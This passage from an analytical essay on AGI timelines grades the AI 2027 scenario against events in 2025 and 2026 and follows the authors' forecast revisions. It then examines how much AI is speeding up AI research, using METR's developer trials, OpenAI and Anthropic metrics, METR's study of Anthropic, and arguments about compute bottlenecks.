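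- **Benchmarks.** The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs, reaches 85% by mid-2025.
- **Money.** The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025. In 2026 it reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion.
- **Computing power.** In late 2025 OpenBrain's newest public model has used 10²⁷ operations in training, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. A year later its chips need 6 gigawatts of power.
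- **Uplift to AI research.** OpenBrain improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would without AI, about twice as fast by the end of the year, and three times as fast in January 2027.

The last of these drives the rest of the plot. An uplift of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it, including the time spent waiting for experiments. It applies only to better algorithms, which the authors considered about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, so an uplift of m speeds up progress as a whole by a factor of

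½ + ½ × m

which is 1.25 for an uplift of 1.5, and 2 for an uplift of 3.

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so by their own forecasts AGI was more likely than not to arrive later than in the scenario.

### The February 2026 grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast real events are progressing relative to the scenario. A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, and 50% means that they are taking twice as long as predicted.

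The leading company's valuation is an example of how the pace is calculated. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, which is 2/6, or about 33%, of the scenario's pace. Lifland later gave the official grade as 44%, in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts. The difference may come from the exact dates, because adding less than three weeks to the scenario's two months would account for it.

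| Quantity | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon for coding | A central run of the authors' 2025 model | Very close to it | 104% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 44% |
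| Computing power | Rapid growth | Similar growth, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |
| Uplift to AI research | Rising from its level in April 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario began | 17% |

Two of these grades are less reliable than they look. The SWE-bench miss may partly reflect the benchmark's faulty tests. The time-horizon grade depends on which curve one uses, because the first published graph contained an error. Against that graph's curve, the pace was 66% instead of 104%.

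The AI Futures Project summed up the numbers as "roughly 65%" of the scenario's pace, based on averages over categories that ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of them were about computing power. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because its main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of computing will produce. That reason is sensible, but the choice changes the projected dates. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin in December 2027 and end in superintelligence in mid-2029. At 84%, it would begin in May 2027 and end in July 2028. The AI Futures Project settled on mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

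They judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents had appeared, struggled to gain wide use, and begun to change programming. The main exception was the race between companies. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but they estimated that the real leading company was at most two months ahead. Some of the correct predictions were easy. They admitted this about their description of how companies train a model to follow written principles, which was already true when they published it.

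### Why uplift scored 17%

Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, so its grade of 17% should count for more than the average of 65%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that people were misreading the 17%. They had lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in April 2025, when the story starts. By their new estimates, uplift rose about as fast as they had predicted, but from a lower starting point.

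A pace measure can give a very low grade even when uplift grows at the predicted rate, if uplift started lower than the scenario assumed. In a made-up example, the scenario has uplift rise from 1.20 to 1.40 over ten months, while the revised estimates have it rise from 1.03 to 1.23. Both rise by 0.20, but the scenario reached 1.23 after only 1.5 months, so the pace is 1.5 months out of ten, or 15%. If uplift kept growing at the predicted rate, the pace would climb towards 100% even though growth had not sped up.

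This one item lowered the overall grade considerably. If the overall grade of 58% to 66% is an equally weighted average of five categories, the other four must have averaged between 68% and 78%. But leaving uplift out would be wrong, because a lower starting point is a real delay, and uplift is what is supposed to make 2027 different from 2026. Lifland also pointed out that nobody can observe uplift directly, so its grade compares two educated guesses.

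*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue had overtaken the scenario's prediction, but the rise from 65% is not a clean measure of acceleration because the authors had also changed what they were grading. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, one of which had gone badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and they split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models. Their largest error was on public concern about AI, which had not moved in the survey they had chosen. They also called the scenario's chapter on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In that chapter the Chinese government merges the country's AI research into one national effort, and they had seen no sign of that.

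### Later, earlier, then much earlier

The authors use the scenario as one input to their forecasts, which they have revised often. The table gives their median dates for two milestones, AGI and the "automated coder". AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The 2025 dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

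| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts later in 2025 mostly because they had rethought them. Lifland cited corrections to the group's forecasting model, a trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down, and then early results from a new forecasting model. Kokotajlo cited improved forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. His remark in November 2025 that events were running somewhat behind the scenario came closest to applying a test set in advance.

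The next change relied more on signals named in advance. In February 2026 the authors said they would watch uplift studies, the revenue and valuations of AI companies, the coding time horizon, and other benchmarks that year. In April they brought their dates forward by about a year and a half, mainly because the time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much, which was not a signal on any list. At a steady doubling time of four months, that alone brings the date forward by log₂(3) × 4, or about six months. The AI Futures Project also mentioned the explosive growth of coding agents, whose revenue was on the February list.

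In August the dates moved only a little, but the method changed. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, so the authors turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the amount by which it exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were a coding uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20 for an automated coder. The time remaining is

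5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the present value. With the 4 that Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey, the same formula gives 13 months. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as a rough lower bound, it gives 44. The group's full model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, produced the earlier date in the table.

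### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, the forecasts jumped. A small team from METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they calculated was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

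Until then, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. All the authors now thought it likely to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

This revision relies more than any of their others on a signal named in advance. Uplift was first on the February list, the scenario had given it a value of 1.9 for the end of 2026, and the August model had included a probability for the result. By the formula above, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires an uplift to research of 2.4. But nobody had specified how to measure uplift, and the measurement is imprecise. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If 1.4 is right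 and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. That requires an uplift of only 1.6, which would put actual progress behind the scenario instead of ahead of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even that evidence might not show which figure is right.

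The authors' use of the number is also open to question. One of their methods kept only the model runs in which the speed-up reached 1.7 by November, which gave a median of February 2027 for the AI researcher. The model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, which is a reason to doubt the model as well as a reason to select its fastest runs. The authors looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion. They also used simpler extrapolations of uplift, automation and research skill, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

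Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were responding to evidence months later than they should have, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace of development.

### Assessments from outside

The forecasting company FutureSearch was the most cautious contributor to the scenario's original timelines forecast. It expected a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do everything the best engineer at an AI company does but much faster and more cheaply, in 2032. It thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would slow progress. During 2025 the authors' dates moved towards FutureSearch's, which seemed to support its forecast, but in early 2026 they moved away again.

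FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, published in April 2026, brought the company's own date forward by one year, to 2031. The company made the change less because of the trends than because of an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and the news. In the scenario, the training that teaches OpenBrain's model to write code also makes it a good hacker. Anthropic had just reported that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into software emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and had restricted the model to about 40 organisations. OpenBrain likewise keeps a dangerous model to itself in January 2027. FutureSearch also pointed to the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic and the quarrel that followed, although in the story the government's early dealings with OpenBrain are quiet and friendly.

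FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not measure how many details were right, and a reader looking for parallels will find more of them than failures. The hacking result, which came early, is evidence about capability, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. A one-year revision seems about right given this evidence.

Second Thoughts raised a problem that the July 2025 workshop had also met: the view behind AI 2027 and the view that AI's effects will be slower and more complicated do not differ much in their predictions until AI can match people across the board. Second Thoughts added the word "much" after Lifland objected that there would be plenty of earlier evidence, though it would need careful interpretation. A commenter on Second Thoughts said that AI 2027 is two stories, one in which things carry on as normal until early 2027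 and one in which everything changes at once, and that the accuracy of the first does not imply that the second is accurate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", has the same structure. A scorecard compiled two years later rated three of its eight major predictions as on track: models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and investment, which had exceeded the essay's forecast. It rated one as wrong, because freely downloadable models, which Aschenbrenner had expected to fade, were only three to six months behind the best. The scorecard left open whether AGI would arrive by 2027 and whether the US government would start its own AGI project, and called it too early to judge the predicted intelligence explosion and the superintelligence to follow.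 So the successes were again continuations of trends, and the claims that made the essay controversial had not yet been tested. The scorecard improved on a bare list of grades by stating what would reverse them. For example, the grade on downloadable models would change if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations in a row.

### What a good grade is evidence of

*AI 2027* had said much the same about its own forecasts. For 2025 and 2026 it mostly extrapolated existing trends. From 2027 the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which it described as much less predictable, and it called it plausible that the events of that year would unfold up to five times faster or slower. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* found that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. That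 record supports the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 more than those from 2027 on, because trends were fairly steady over those four years.

By the scenario's own numbers, the February grades could reveal little about the feedback loop. In early 2026, its uplift of 1.5 makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI. If AI gave researchers no help at all, progress would then be at 1/1.25, or 80%, of the scenario's pace, and closer to 100% during 2025, when the scenario's uplift was smaller. The authors' averages of the same results ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on the method. That range is wider than the loop's effect, so someone who rejected the loop entirely could have accepted every grade.

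Adjusting the remaining dates in proportion to the pace so far has the same weakness. It stretches the takeoff by the same factor as the years before it, although different things may limit each period. Computing power and revenue could stay on schedule through 2026, and automated research could still stall for lack of chips, as Erdil expects.

The test becomes clearer from January 2027. With an uplift of 3, the scenario's progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, so the gap between it and a world without the loop should show up under any reasonable average. The indicators for the end of 2026 already conflict, however. In a central run of the AI 2027 team's 2025 model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. Extending METR's recent trend gives roughly 16 hours, and the horizon would reach 120 hours only around November 2027. The time horizon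 is therefore about ten months behind the scenario, while uplift is five months ahead on the team's reading of METR's report. Either AI helps researchers more than its performance on long tasks suggests, or one of the two measurements is misleading.

Even a confirmed speed-up in research would test only the first half of the mechanism. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at research to one that surpasses experts at everything, because that may need data from other fields that researchers cannot gather quickly. METR's evidence does not bear on that step. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive, in which case AI accounts for less of the speed-up.

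A missed date might not settle the matter either. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow down, 2027 could pass without a superhuman researcher and leave the forecast untested.

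## The automation of AI research

The feedback loop in the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research, could determine how much the remaining obstacles to AGI matter. If the loop is strong, AI could reach AGI in months, even if that takes new ideas, because automated researchers would be looking for them. If it is weak, the remaining problems will take about as long to solve as they would have without it. People with short and long timelines therefore both treat the pace of AI research as one of the most informative signals.

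In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would run three times as fast as before during some two-year period before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. This 12-point gap would shrink to 2.5 points if AI outdid people on month-long research projects, a result the forecasters had said would teach them more than RE-Bench. The two groups still disagreed about how such an acceleration would affect the world. For each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy consumption doubling within a year, the median chance was over 18% among the experts and less than 0.5% among the superforecasters. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

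*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is a more personal commitment. Defining "4x more productive" is harder than it looks.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Claims about automated research usually concern one of four things:

- **The share of code written by AI** counts lines or changes, whatever they are worth.
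- **The share of tasks completed** is how often AI finishes the jobs people give it.
- **Uplift to a worker** is how many times as much a person gets done with AI as without it.
- **The speed-up of overall progress** is how many times faster AI systems improve than they would without AI's help.

AI can write most of the code while doing only a small share of the research work, and it can do a large share of the work without speeding research up much. If AI writes 90% of the code and coding used to fill a third of a researcher's week, AI now does work that used to take 30% of the week. Even if it writes that code instantly, the researcher gets through the same mix of work only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast.

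This is Amdahl's law, which in full is

uplift = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the uplift is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Uplift if AI is 10 times faster | Uplift if AI is 100 times faster |
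|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

If AI does each task ten times as fast as people, automating the last 5% of the work adds more to the overall speed of research than automating the first 80%. Both sides should therefore expect to see only a modest speedup at first, even when AI already does most of the work, and that speedup is little evidence of what happens once people have no tasks left.

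Faster researchers also do not speed up progress by the same factor, because they have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI did half of all research work ten times faster than people do, the work as a whole would get done about 1.8 times as fast. With the same chips, algorithms would then improve 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4, times as fast. If better algorithms are half of AI progress, as AI 2027 assumes, overall progress would be ½ + ½ × 1.4, or 1.2, times as fast, a speedup of only about 20%.

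### Experiments on software developers

Of the four quantities, uplift to a worker is the easiest to measure by experiment. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

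In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
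| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero effect, but METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures because developers had become so reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. One said he avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

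Leaving out a few tasks on which AI helps a lot can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI is no help and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the one long task, the trial will show no saving.

Other problems were less severe or could bias the result either way. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Some chose different tasks because they had AI, and the time saved on an unimportant task overstates the benefit.

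METR called its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the speed-up. Its *Progress Report* (2026) was firmer about the direction, stating that newer models cause "material acceleration". That conclusion depends more on interviews and on the argument about withheld tasks than on the measured times. Still, by early 2026 the 2025 slowdown was no longer reliable evidence that AI would not speed up research, because it was measured with tools that developers had since replaced and among people who knew their own code extremely well.

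METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Surveys are cheaper but more prone to error. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspected that its staff were thinking of its earlier finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's internal survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor.

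### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

AI companies can measure things that outside trials cannot. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person. This ratio measures effort rather than achievement, since eight hours of failed work by an agent count as much as eight hours of successful work.

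OpenAI's success rates are more useful. A second post in November, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), estimated that in October agents completed, without any help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that they failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

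A rough estimate of uplift from the overall success rate assumes that these tasks were a researcher's whole job, that successes took none of the researcher's time and that failures saved none. This gives an uplift of 1/0.77, or 1.3, in March and 1/0.54, or 1.9, in October. The real uplift could be higher, because agents also save time on tasks they finish with help. In the six months before September, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The real uplift could also be lower, because people only hand over some of their work, and they presumably choose the parts that suit an agent.

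In its best-known figure, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argued that the figure still implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

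Estimates like this are based on the idea that engineers use more code when it takes less effort to produce. They probably now write code for purposes that didn't justify the effort before, such as extra tests and one-off tools, so each additional piece is worth less. If they had kept the same mix of work, eight times as much code would have meant eight times as much of everything. In a simple model of these diminishing returns, output grows in proportion to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output.

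### METR's study of Anthropic

METR investigated Anthropic and tried to measure directly how much overall progress had sped up. The main results prompted the AI 2027 team to shorten its forecasts in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff in the company between 12 August and 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which includes models the company has not released.

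Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

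A benchmark index can also miss differences in how useful models are at work. In the test that Hong reported, no model did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of employees, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. A doubling in the growth of index scores therefore need not mean that usefulness is growing twice as fast.

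METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. This figure is a judgement, and most of the evidence for it is secret. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the result.

The formulas above give the uplift to researchers that each possible speed-up would require. The third column applies if the computing power available for experiments is what it would have been without AI. The fourth applies if the company increased that computing power in proportion to the uplift.

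| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of algorithms | Uplift needed, same chips | Uplift needed, chips increased in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 3.0 |

Cotra (2026) made a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimating that doubling the overall pace of progress would at first take a fourfold to ninefold uplift. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and she guessed that it would now have to be about tenfold. At that level, each researcher gets about ten working days in each calendar day, which is worth more than a team of ten. She noted that the figure is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff have informally reported, though METR's first trial gave people reason to distrust self-reports.

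An uplift that large is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reported results. By Amdahl's law, AI working at ten times human speed would have to do about 96% of the work to produce an uplift of 7.4, but OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better than OpenAI's agents, or Anthropic's progress may have sped up by less than a factor of two.

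Another explanation, which Tadepalli suspects, is that Anthropic gave its more productive researchers more chips for experiments. This is compatible with METR's finding, which concerns the computing used for training, not experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research computing grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

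### What people had committed to beforehand

Anthropic had published a threshold for this signal before METR finished its work. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version of the company's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if the company observes or expects capability gains at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation, rather than more computing power, must also be a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on her reading of METR's findings, Cotra thought it already had.

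The threshold is clearer than most, but the measurement is too imprecise to show when a company crosses it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning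 threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's main estimate is well above that range. METR also estimates a factor of 1.4 using all companies' models. If 80% of that acceleration is due to AI, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. Mowshowitz changed his mind only a little, because Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

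In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, a proxy for the speed-up in AI research, which it did not forecast directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' medians as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, or five problems out of 15. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so the frontier had moved less than the individual scores suggest. The result shows that the experts underestimated AI's coding skill, but it is weak evidence that they would also have underestimated its effect on research, because by Amdahl's law the parts of research that AI doesn't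 speed up limit the overall gain.

METR's 2025 study defines a threefold acceleration more carefully, as "effective compute" growing as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both chips and algorithms by measuring how much more computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match a new model. METR's estimate for Anthropic uses a different unit and a later baseline, so it cannot show how close the company is to that threshold.

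Anthropic had also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author restated this prediction in falsifiable terms, gave it about a 6% chance, and regretted that Anthropic had not specified intermediate milestones. OpenAI has at least named a next step, an automated AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

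### Whether chips or judgement will hold research back

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that AI now helps researchers, but they disagree about what happens as the help grows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of computing power the best objection to the idea that AI could keep improving its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. An automated researcher can think of experiments faster than a company's chips can run them.

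Greenblatt's formula already includes this problem in a mild form. Multiplying labour by 100 with the same chips speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 13, and there is no limit to the speedup from adding more labour. A stricter view applies Amdahl's law, with experiments as the part of the work that AI cannot speed up. If waiting for experiments takes 45% of the time, and only more chips can shorten the wait, then extra labour can make algorithms improve at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as fast.

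The two views give similar predictions at small uplifts but differ more at large ones. An uplift of 1.8 speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 on the mild view and 1.3 on the strict one, while an uplift of 7.4 speeds it up by 3.0 and 1.9. For Anthropic's overall progress to become twice as fast, algorithms must improve about three times as fast. METR's result could therefore refute the strict view, but only if the computing power for experiments did not grow unusually fast. This makes Tadepalli's question about research chips one of the most important in the dispute.

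Events at OpenAI in August suggest that researchers there are short of chips. Security restrictions on the Astra model cut the computing power allotted to models of its class by 59% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other uses waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarce. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

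In a sceptical 2025 forecast, Erdil gave only a 10% chance of a tenfold speed-up in algorithms with at most twice the chips. The forecast remains untested. By Greenblatt's formula, such a speed-up would require an uplift of about 37. A threefold speed-up at one company is a step in that direction, but it is consistent with Erdil's view.

Research judgement is the other possible bottleneck. OpenAI says people still set priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose when to scale up. When it sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. The volume of output is a poor measure of judgement, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while a new training pipeline takes thousands of lines. Direct tests are better evidence, and models showed poor judgement on Epoch AI's and on the evaluation-design task that Kinniment and colleagues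 set.

AI with poor judgement could still speed up research considerably before that weakness limits the loop. If choosing what to work on takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI cannot help with it, research can still speed up nearly tenfold. OpenAI says of its own work that, as automation proceeds, the tasks AI does worst will take up more of people's time and become the important bottlenecks. A researcher who chooses better experiments also needs fewer chips, so AI with good judgement would ease the bottlenecks in both judgement and chips, while AI that only writes code faster would make the chip shortage worse.

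### Who can see the signal

Anyone could check most of the signals in earlier sections by reading olympiad scores or running a model on a benchmark. But the speed-up of AI research happens inside a few companies, often with models that nobody else can use. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and no change of pace before or after it, but that the scores of unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

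METR saw those scores, along with data on training, forecasts for a future model, and the company's own estimates of the speed-up. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said its redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. This problem will recur, because the best evidence that a company has learned to do research faster is likely to show its rivals how to do the same.

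Under this arrangement, METR could still state its overall conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had affected them, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. An outside check matters more than usual here because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons to appear fast-moving to investors and safe to regulators.

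To check a claimed speed-up for themselves, outsiders would need at least the following:

- **Computing power for experiments**, reported separately from training and for several years, to test Tadepalli's explanation.
- **Dated scores for unreleased models** on tests that an outside group runs, so that the company cannot choose the benchmarks.
- **Trials inside the company**, in which researchers do the same fixed tasks with and without AI.
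- **The details of staff surveys.** Redwood Research asked Anthropic for the exact question behind its fourfold figure, how long people had spent answering it, and whether the company itself believed the result.

Without any of this, outsiders can track the models that Anthropic releases. METR estimates that AECI is rising by 29 points a year, up from about 15. If the acceleration is real and continues, and if Epoch AI's public index has a similar scale, the score of Anthropic's best public model on that index should rise by nearly 30 points between October 2026 and October 2027. A gain of 15 would suggest that the acceleration had ended or had never been as large as METR estimated, unless Anthropic had withheld its best models.

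## Adoption, revenue and market signals

Newman thought the most important question was probably how much AI is speeding up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would see the answer. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* therefore lists signs that the public could watch for. Many concern how people use AI, such as whether they give it long tasks, whether it spreads beyond enthusiasts, and how much companies spend on it.

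### Newman's two scenarios

In the slow scenario, reasoning models keep improving, but only on self-contained tasks with clear answers. Problems that take people more than a few hours prove especially hard. Agents lose track of their plans and fall for scams, and pundits still announce the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030. Firms keep finding more tasks to hand to AI, but inertia and regulation limit the pace. AI makes researchers only about twice as fast, and investment may dip for a while.

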